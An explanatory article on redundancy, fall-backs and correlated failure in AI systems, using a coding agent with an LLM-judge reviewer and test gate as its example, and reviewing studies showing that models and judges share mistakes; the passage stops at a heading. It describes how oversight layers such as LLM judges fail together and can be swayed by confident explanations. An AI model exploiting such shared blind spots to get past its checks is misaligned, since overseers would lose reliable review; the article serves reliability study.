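# Redundancy, fall-back and dependence on other agents in AI system design

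## What do redundancy, fall-back and dependence mean in an AI system?

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do a job or catch an error, so that a single failure does not cause harm. A fall-back is what a system is designed to do when its normal way of working fails or cannot be trusted. Dependence means that one part can only do its work if other parts have done theirs. Designers need redundancy and fall-backs because most parts of a system are dependent in this way. Engineers developed these ideas for computers, aircraft and nuclear reactors long before AI systems existed.

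These ideas bear on AI because many AI systems now do more than answer one question with one model. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and carry out tasks in many steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe organisations that link several such agents, with one agent processing new employees, another giving them computer access and a third setting up their pay. Their main warning is that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together, because one agent's errors can spread to the others and grow.

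### A coding agent and the parts around it

For example, someone might ask a coding agent that maintains an online shop to add discount codes to the checkout page. The agent writes a plan and calls a search tool to find the relevant files and documentation. It assigns the page to one sub-agent and the price calculation to another, then combines their work. A second model reviews the result. Finally, a program called an automatic gate runs the tests and puts the new code live if the tests pass and the reviewer has approved it.

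A system depends on another agent, model, tool or person if a failure in that other part makes the system's result wrong or missing. The coding agent depends on its search tool. If the tool is down, the result is missing and somebody will probably notice. If the tool returns an old page about how the shop rounds its prices, the agent may write wrong code without any error message, which is usually worse.

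Delegation is narrower than dependence. It means giving another agent a task and some authority over how to do it. The coding agent delegates the price calculation to a sub-agent, which chooses its own method. The coding agent also depends on the search tool, which only answers a query, and on the electricity supply, but it delegates to neither.

A check is a part that examines a result and can stop it or send it back. The gate and the reviewing model are both checks. The reviewing model is an example of what researchers call an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output or proposed action. Checks provide redundancy in catching errors, while a second search tool that can be used when the first does not respond provides redundancy in doing the job. Either kind helps only against the failures it covers. For example, a test suite with no test for discount codes will not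 catch a mistake in them.

If the reviewing model does not answer, the gate could hold the change until it does, call an engineer, or let the change through. Each of these is a fall-back, and the last is a bad one. A spare part is meant to keep the whole job going, but a fall-back may keep only part of it going. For example, the shop might keep its old checkout page for a day, leaving customers without discount codes.

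### Parts in series and parts in parallel

The plan, the search, the two sub-tasks and the final assembly are in series, which means that all of them must work for the change to come out right. If their failures are independent, so that one part's failure does not change the chance of another's, the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the separate chances. Ten steps that are each 99% reliable all succeed 90.4% of the time (0.99^10), and a hundred such steps all succeed 36.6% of the time. To finish a hundred-step task nine times in ten, an agent would need steps that are each about 99.9% reliable. A system can therefore be mediocre even when each of its parts is very good, although this calculation is simplified because it assumes that no later step notices and repairs an earlier mistake.

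Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough for the system to work. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. A third circuit lowers this to one in a thousand.

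The assumption that parts fail independently matters much more for parallel parts than for a chain. In a chain, failures that tend to occur together do no extra harm, and even help slightly, because some of them fall on runs that another failure has already spoiled. In parallel parts, they reduce the benefit of redundancy. For example, if whatever disables one brake circuit always disables the other, the second circuit adds no protection.

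Whether two parts are in series or in parallel also depends on what counts as a failure. If the failure is a bug reaching customers, the reviewer and the gate are in parallel, since both must miss the bug. They are in series if the failure is the rejection of a correct change, since either can reject it. An extra check that works as intended can therefore also block more correct changes. If the reviewer and the gate each wrongly reject 5% of correct changes, independently, together they reject almost 10%.

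In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could compute reliably with unreliable components by running copies of a circuit and taking the majority output. N-version programming later extended the idea to separately written programs. Aviation started from the consequences of failure. A US rule reprinted by Farnam Street requires designers to make any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing "extremely improbable", and to consider each system both separately and in relation to the others.

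### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

The nuclear industry contributed defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, reprinted in NEI Magazine, safety should not depend wholly on any single element of a plant's design, construction, maintenance or operation. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives a fuller account with five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails. The right-hand column below gives a loose counterpart for the coding agent.

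| Level | In a nuclear plant | In the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious design and good construction prevent abnormal operation | Clear instructions and narrow permissions |
| 2 | Control and surveillance systems detect failures | The reviewer and the gate stop a faulty change |
| 3 | Safety systems control accidents that the designers planned for | A monitor switches off the new feature when prices go wrong |
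| 4 | Staff limit a severe accident | Engineers restore the last good version of the shop |
| 5 | Emergency services reduce harm outside the plant | The company refunds customers and corrects their records |

The advisory group considered the independence of the levels a key element of the scheme. It singled out fire, flooding and earthquakes, because one such event can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. This is called a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for one shared reason. The group also said that having several protections does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. That rule is easy to break in software, where a team may well leave the gate open during a reviewer outage because the tests are still running. In a later report on small reactors, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*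 (2024), the group still considered the concept valid but wanted stronger independence between levels. It warned that small reactors on one site may be more prone to common-cause failure, and noted that some share a control room or a cooling pool.

In the best-known analogy for defence in depth, the British psychologist James Reason compared each layer of protection to a slice of Swiss cheese (*Human error*, Reason 2000). Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

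Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions arise from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and can lie dormant for years. In the coding agent, a wrong line in the price calculation corresponds to an active failure, and a test suite that has never covered the checkout page is a latent condition. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because people can find and fix them before anything goes wrong, while the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

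*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese picture to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later suggested the cheese, and Reason used it in 2000 for medical readers who were less familiar with the subject. Critics have since called the model simplistic and too general. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it, but the picture doesn't help designers estimate how often the holes will line up, which is the main thing they need to know.

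Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the value of redundancy depends heavily on whether failures are independent. They report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cite defence in depth when describing their approach to safety. Suppose a developer has ten safety techniques, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and we can't work out where from the number of layers alone.

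### How added protection can reduce safety

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought an extra safety layer could help cause accidents, not just fail to help or raise false alarms. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls that his idea of a "normal accident" came from a paper he had to write on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A normal accident happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Two or more failures interact in a way that no designer expected, because the system is complex, and the trouble then spreads faster than anyone can stop it, because the parts are tightly coupled. Safeguards add complexity, which makes room for more such interactions. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe an example in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that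 engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow concluded that some systems, including existing nuclear plants, should not exist at all. Dulac and colleagues accept much of his case against redundancy but think this conclusion is too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. In a later essay, Perrow himself recommends a similar approach, using modules that keep a failure from spreading. For the shop, denying the agent access to the payment code may well do more good than adding a third reviewer, but only if the agent can do its job without that access.

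After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) made the argument against redundancy more exact by describing three ways that adding guards might reduce security.

The first is common-cause failure, where the added part brings a new way for everything to fail. Sagan's example, in the extracts that Farnam Street reprints, is the number of engines on an airliner. Suppose the aircraft can fly on any one engine, but 40% of engine failures are fires or explosions that destroy the rest. If each engine has a small chance p of failing, a single-engine aircraft is lost with probability p. With two engines, almost all the remaining danger is that one of them blows up, which has a probability of about 0.8p. With three it is about 1.2p, which is worse than having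 one engine. Sagan reports that Boeing used an analysis of this kind in choosing two engines for its 777. Similarly, each guard added to a security force might be an insider working for the attackers. In an AI system, a reviewer that shares the coding agent's underlying model may share its blind spots, a danger that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. A new reviewer may also introduce a fault of its own, for instance by breaking working code that it has permission to edit.

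Sagan's second way is shirking, where people do less because they believe that others will take up the slack. Guards can do this because, unlike mechanical spares, they are aware of each other. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects the same effect behind the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently installed upside down although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. The weak point of Sagan's argument is the strength of the effect, which he assumed, as Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each further guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone. If one alert guard is enough, two guards give 84% protection, four give 76%, and six give none. Bunn instead had each new guard leave the others with 85% of their former effectiveness,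 and protection no longer collapsed. With 95%, protection rose to nearly 100% and stayed there far beyond any number of guards that Sagan had considered. Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on the real figure.

The most obvious AI counterpart to shirking is the engineer who skims a code change because a model has already approved it. It is less clear whether models themselves shirk. As far as anyone knows, an LLM judge has no wish to save effort, but it may approve a change more readily if its instructions mention that tests will run afterwards. It may also agree with the coding agent's explanation because it sounds confident.

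The third way is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because protection exists. Sagan's main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather caused the rubber O-rings in a booster joint to fail. The joint had two rings, and engineers regarded the second as a backup. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had stiffened both. Other accounts of the decision emphasize pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of known defects.

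A software team overcompensates when it responds to a new reviewing model by deploying ten times as often, giving the agent access to payments, or dropping human review. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* suggests why this can go unnoticed. In the simulated guard force, overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system in a state that a common-cause failure could easily upset.

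## How much does a second check add when failures are correlated?

Dung and Mai's two extremes are techniques that fail independently and techniques that always fail together, and the range between them is too wide to plan with. Statisticians and reliability engineers have several ways to narrow it, which differ mainly in the assumed reason that parts fail together.

### The joint miss rate of two checks

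Suppose the reviewing model and the automatic gate that guard the online shop each miss 10% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate, meaning the share of faulty changes that both let through, is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, the reviewer passes 100 and the gate stops 90 of those, leaving 10.

If the misses are not independent, we also need phi (φ), the correlation between them. Score each check 1 when it misses a faulty change and 0 when it catches one. The covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus the product of the separate miss rates, p₁ and p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives φ. Rearranged, this becomes:

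joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss rates are 0.1, the square root is 0.09. At φ = 0.4 the joint miss rate is 1% plus 3.6%, or 4.6%. Of the 100 faulty changes that get past the reviewer, the gate now stops 54 instead of 90. The gate is still worth having, but a team that had planned on 1% would see 4.6 times as many faults reach customers. Real checks can be about this strongly correlated. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the agent actions they should have blocked. Both judges missed the same 5.2% of actions, while independence predicted 1.1%.

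A given value of φ can mean different things for different pairs, because φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. If one check misses 5% of faults and the other 20% (again invented figures), φ can be at most 0.46. At that value, the weaker check also misses every fault that the better one misses, so it adds nothing. For this reason Yang reports φ alongside its maximum. φ also has a minimum, which for two checks that each miss 10% is about −0.11, reached when they never miss the same fault.

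### A cause that strikes every part at once

Reliability engineers often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain it, a share β of each part's failures comes from causes that strike every part at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If any one of n parts is enough, and each fails with probability p, then approximately:

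joint failure rate = ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp

Suppose p = 0.1 and β = 0.3. With two checks, the first term is 0.07², or 0.49%, and the second is 3%, for a total of about 3.5%. A third check lowers the total to 3.03%. More checks can't bring it below 3%, because the second term does not depend on n. After the second check, almost the only way to improve the system is to reduce the shared causes, for instance by running the reviewer and the gate on different cloud providers.

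A β of 0.3 would be very poor for hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist that reaches 0.3 only when an assessor gives every item the worst grade, including separation, similarity, training and testing. The checklist in the IEC 61508 standard gives values between 0.005 and 0.1, depending on the type of equipment. For a first, cautious screening, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggested 0.1 in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988). Fitting the model to Yang's two judges gives a β of about 0.46. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that hardware values would be too optimistic for pairs of language models.

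The beta factor model assumes that a shared cause disables either every part or none, but records from nuclear plants show that shared causes often disable only some parts. According to the 1988 guidance, the model is only slightly pessimistic for up to three or four parts, and too pessimistic beyond that. The NRC now uses a model with separate probabilities for two parts failing together, three parts, and so on. Its current handbook still describes the beta factor as useful when data are scarce, as they usually are for AI systems.

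### Why programs written separately still fail together

The beta-factor model fits power cuts and cloud outages well, but it fits mistakes in reasoning less well. Components can make mistakes together when they are given the same hard case, even if no external event disrupts them.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that in N-version programming, programs do not necessarily fail independently even when completely separate teams write them. Early supporters of the method had tended to assume that failures would be independent if the teams did not talk to each other.

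Their argument starts from the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x). This is the share of all the programs that teams might write to the specification that would fail on x. Now pick two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On the particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so for any one input their failures are independent. To get the joint failure rate in use, we average θ(x)² over the inputs that users actually send. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and the average of θ is just p, the failure rate of a single program. Therefore:

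joint failure rate = p² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, so the joint rate is never below p². It equals p² only if every input is equally hard, which hardly ever happens.

Suppose, with invented figures, that programs fail on 2% of attempts at easy inputs and 82% of attempts at hard ones, and that 90% of inputs are easy. A single program fails 10% of the time (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82). Two programs both fail 6.8% of the time (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²), of which 1% is p² and the other 5.8% is the variance. If the first program fails, the input is 82% likely to be hard, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 10% to 68%.

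Even highly reliable programs can fail together far more often than independence would predict. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the rest vary in difficulty. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they both fail 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often. When failures are rare, they tend to be concentrated on a few difficult inputs, where a second program is also most likely to fail.

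The same formula covers running one model twice. If an LLM judge's answers are somewhat random, two runs on the same code change are independent for that change, and θ is the judge's chance of missing the fault in it. If the judge always gives the same answer to a given change, θ is either 0 or 1 and the variance is p(1 − p). The joint miss rate is then p, so the second run adds nothing.

The table compares the invented examples as the number of checks grows. Each check alone misses 10% of faults, and any one check can stop a fault.

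| Number of checks | Independent | β = 0.3 | Easy and hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | under 0.000001% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

When some inputs are easy and others are hard, extra checks keep helping, but slowly. It takes twelve of them to get down to the 1% that two independent checks would achieve. We would also have misjudged which of the last two systems does better with ten checks if we had measured only two.

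Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might have produced. A particular pair can do better, and might even fail on completely different inputs. Pairs can also do worse, because real teams rarely work as separately as the formula assumes. Littlewood and colleagues note that one team may find a mistake in the shared specification, and the project manager then sends a correction to everyone. AI coding agents also share a great deal. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs written by such agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Two or more programs failed together on 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

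### Checks that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all draw from the same pool of possible programs, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption. They let a project force its teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

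joint failure rate = p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. To show how much this matters, the comparison below keeps the first check from the invented example above, which misses 2% of easy faults and 82% of hard ones, and varies the second. Each second check also misses 10% of faults overall.

| Second check | Misses on easy faults | Misses on hard faults | Joint miss rate |
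|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 2% | 82% | 6.8% |
| Somewhat different | 5% | 55% | 4.6% |
| Equally good at both | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Strong where the first is weak | 11% | 1% | 0.28% |

All four second checks would look identical if a team tested each one alone, yet the last lets through about one twenty-fourth as many faults as the first. A team therefore can't tell from a second check's low overall miss rate whether it catches the faults that the first check misses.

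Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the idea from software to hardware, where the "inputs" are operating environments that are harsher or milder on components. There, too, forced diversity could in theory do better than independence.

It is doubtful that real projects often achieve a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application. One experiment did find a negative covariance, but they call that case contrived, and establishing it took dozens of programs, which no ordinary project has. They claim, more modestly, that two methods will never have exactly the same difficulty function. If so, forced diversity should do at least somewhat better than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts, provided that the programs are equally reliable on their own.

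In the example above, a second check that missed 95% of the hard faults would leave a joint miss rate of at least 7.8%, however different its mistakes were on the easy faults. That is worse than repeating the first method. Before replacing a strong second reviewer with a weaker one from another developer, a team would need to know how well the weaker one catches the faults that currently get through.

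### Majority votes and the Condorcet jury theorem

So far, any one check could stop a fault, which also means more false alarms. Three independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of good changes (an invented figure) together reject 14.3% of them. A majority vote cuts this to 0.7%, because two checks must now be wrong about the same change. The cost is that two checks can also outvote one that has found a real fault. For three independent checks with miss rate p, the chance that at least two miss is:

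majority miss rate = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 0.1 this is 2.7% plus 0.1%, or 2.8%. That is much better than the 10% for a single check, but far worse than the 0.1% for three checks that can each stop a change alone.

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem assumes that voters decide independently, are equally accurate, and are each right more than half the time. Under these assumptions, a larger jury deciding by majority vote is always more reliable (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If five independent checks are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.86% of the time. A jury of 101 voters who are each right only 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time.

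Both conclusions can fail when failures are correlated. In the invented case from earlier, each check misses 2% of easy faults and 82% of hard ones. At least two of three checks will usually miss a hard fault, so a majority vote misses 91% of hard faults and 9.3% of faults overall, barely better than a single check. With five checks the overall miss rate rises to 9.6%, and with a very large number it approaches 10%, because the majority then catches nearly every easy fault and misses nearly every hard one.

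This follows a general rule in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of inputs on which most possible voters are wrong, plus half the share on which exactly half are. Voters therefore need to be right more often than not on each input, not just on average. If no input causes more than half of the possible programs to fail, a majority vote is on average no worse than a single program. If some inputs do, adding voters beyond a certain number can raise the failure rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven voters. In their most extreme example, every program was right except on a small set of inputs where 60% were wrong, and a single program failed less often than any majority vote.

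These patterns of difficulty were hypothetical, because nobody had measured real ones. Even in one of the milder cases, where programs failed two times in ten thousand on average and no input made more than a tenth of them fail, it took seventeen versions to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the failures had been independent.

Correlations between pairs of checks also don't determine how often a majority vote misses a fault. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults, and φ is 0.4 for every pair, so that each pair misses 4.6% together. If every fault that gets past two checks also gets past the third, the joint miss rate and the majority miss rate are both 4.6%. If each pair instead misses different faults, so that none gets past all three, letting any check stop a change would catch everything, while a majority vote would miss 13.8%,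 more than a single check. This helps explain why Littlewood and Miller could recommend spreading versions evenly over the available methods when any one version is enough, but found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three votes, where using diverse methods can even be worse than using one.

When agents vote on an answer, it also matters whether their wrong answers match. If three coding agents each compute a different wrong discount, there is no majority, and the system can stop and ask for help. If two of them compute the same wrong discount, the system accepts it as the majority answer.

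### What agreement between checks shows

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a change is good when their joint miss rate is higher. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, and that two checks never reject a good change and each miss 10% of faulty ones. After one approval, the chance that a change is faulty falls from 10% to 1.1%. A second approval would cut that remaining risk about tenfold, to 0.11%, if the checks' misses were independent, but would only roughly halve it, to 0.51%, if the misses were correlated at φ = 0.4.

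A high rate of agreement is little help in judging whether two checks share blind spots. Independent checks that each miss 10% of faults still agree on 82% of them, because both are usually right. Checks with the same miss rates but correlated misses (φ = 0.4) agree on 89%. That difference is small, and a team can't interpret it without knowing the individual miss rates. For example, two independent checks that each miss 5.7% would also agree on 89% of faults, but their joint miss rate would be 0.33%, about one fourteenth of the correlated pair's 4.6%.

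Disagreement between two checks is more informative about a single case than agreement, because at least one check must be wrong and someone can investigate. There is no such signal when both approve a faulty change. To find out how often this happens, a team has to run both checks on changes it already knows are faulty, such as ones with planted bugs, and count how many pass both. Even a clear correlation would not reveal its cause, because hard cases alone can make unrelated checks fail together.

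Establishing a very low joint miss rate takes a lot of testing. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures for failure-free testing, 99% confidence in a rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,600 faulty cases with no joint misses, and a rate below one in ten thousand requires ten times as many. The cases must also resemble those the system will meet in use. If the planted bugs are easier to catch than real ones, the test leaves out the inputs on which the checks are most likely to fail together.

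## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Models from different developers tend to get the same questions wrong, and often give the same wrong answer. A team that chooses a reviewing model from a different company than its coding agent, so that the two have different blind spots, will therefore benefit less than it might hope. The reason for this overlap is less clear, but it determines whether switching to another model would help at all.

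### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. The leaderboards were Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both models picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

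| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer if models picked at random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Same wrong answer in fact | 60% | 42.3% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

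The chance rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. Sharing a developer or an architecture makes two models' mistakes more alike, but most of the agreement remains when they share neither. On HELM, accuracy has a much larger effect than sharing a developer.

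Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. This probably overstates the true correlation, because if the human rater was too harsh on a candidate, two accurate models would both seem too generous. The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been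 unsuitable.

The leaderboard figures show what happens once two models have both failed, so they don't measure how often both fail (the joint miss rate). They therefore matter more for agents that vote on an answer than for a reviewer that can only approve or reject a change.

### LLM judges and models that resemble them

LLM judges tend to overrate their own answers, so some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, suspected that excluding the judge was not enough, because it might also overrate models that resemble it.

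To test this, they needed a measure of resemblance that accuracy does not distort, since accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, counts only agreement beyond what accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts differently from one that is 99% sure. Expected agreement is the same figure for two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and the maximum is 1.

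Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions and agree on 88% of them. Their expected agreement is 81.3%, so their similarity is 0.36. Two weaker models that are each right half the time and agree on 60% of questions have an expected agreement of only 33.3%, so their similarity is 0.40. The weaker pair shares more of its mistakes even though it agrees less often.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although Qwen2.5-7B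 had got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama-3.1-70B had got 51%.

This result can arise without any loyalty on the judge's part. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. A wrong answer that a model shared with the judge counted as right, and a right answer that the judge had missed counted as wrong. Weaker models therefore scored too high, especially those from the judge's own developer, and stronger ones too low. Similarly, a reviewer that would itself have rounded the shop's prices incorrectly is likely to approve a coding agent's change that does so. Shared style might also raise the scores, and Goel and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation.

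Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by dividing 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model only with those from other developers in its group. As models improve, a second one may add less, even while the whole system gets safer. In the earlier invented example, two checks that each missed 10% of faults with φ = 0.4 had a joint miss rate of 4.6%. If better checks each miss 5% and φ rises to 0.6, the joint miss rate falls to 3.1%, but the second check catches only 38% of the faults that get past the first, down from 54%.

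### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The models in those two studies are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 legal questions with four options each. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random guessing would also give a result well above one third. For instance, when only two models fail, that share is always at least half.

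A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answer but that voting can't recover it. The 98.4% is weak evidence for this, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

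The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average model, which was right about 75% of the time. If 15 models with 75% accuracy had made independent mistakes, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared mistakes removed most of the potential benefit of voting. Voting could still be useful to a team that can't find out which model is best.

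Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they take as a sign that ability matters more than training lineage. They may be right, but unlike CAPA, this grouping did not correct for accuracy, so the most accurate models would probably have been grouped together anyway.

### Why the mistakes coincide

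The simplest explanation is that some questions are harder than others. CAPA and the chance rates that Kim and colleagues used both ignore this, even though Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty is enough to make unrelated programs fail together. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Once they had allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues, so the new paper is partly a criticism of Garg's own earlier work.

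However, these difficulty estimates can hide shared causes of error. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so their estimates also absorb how tempting each wrong option is, whatever the reason. If every developer had trained on the same mistaken web page, the question would just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, because the method had estimated what was hard for OpenAI's models in particular. The correlation returned as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent.

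Some shared structure did remain on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of contributors. The models there formed two clusters that matched who had built them and how, rather than the subjects they were good at. Difficulty probably explains much, but not all, of the agreement that the 2025 studies found.

The clearest evidence on shared training data comes from errors with a known source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a test of five models on 59 questions, each based on a published text that officials had later corrected. Most answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% gave the erroneous version, and on three questions all five models gave it. If the models had made these errors independently and at the same rate on every question, the expected number of such questions among the 59 would be far below one.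 On six other questions, though, all five models gave the corrected version.

There is less evidence about shared training methods. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy in models trained further to follow instructions. In their preliminary analysis, switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, did not seem enough to make models differ. Kim and colleagues found that shared architecture had an effect, but models built on the same base may well share training data too. None of these studies varied the data and the training method separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

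In other cases, the question misleads the models. Among the ten hardest questions on Colombian law, two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, but models tended to choose a specific option instead. Two others asked about a document the models hadn't been given, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Using a reviewer from another developer would do little about any of these problems, but supplying the missing document would help every model. For the online shop, this might mean giving the reviewer the written pricing rules so that it doesn't have to guess how the shop rounds.

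The cause of shared mistakes affects what a team should do about them, but not how many faults get past both checks. If the mistakes come from one developer's training, a model with a different training history may catch them. If the case is hard for nearly every model, the second check needs information or a method that the first one lacks, such as running the code.

### Do multiple-choice tests exaggerate the agreement?

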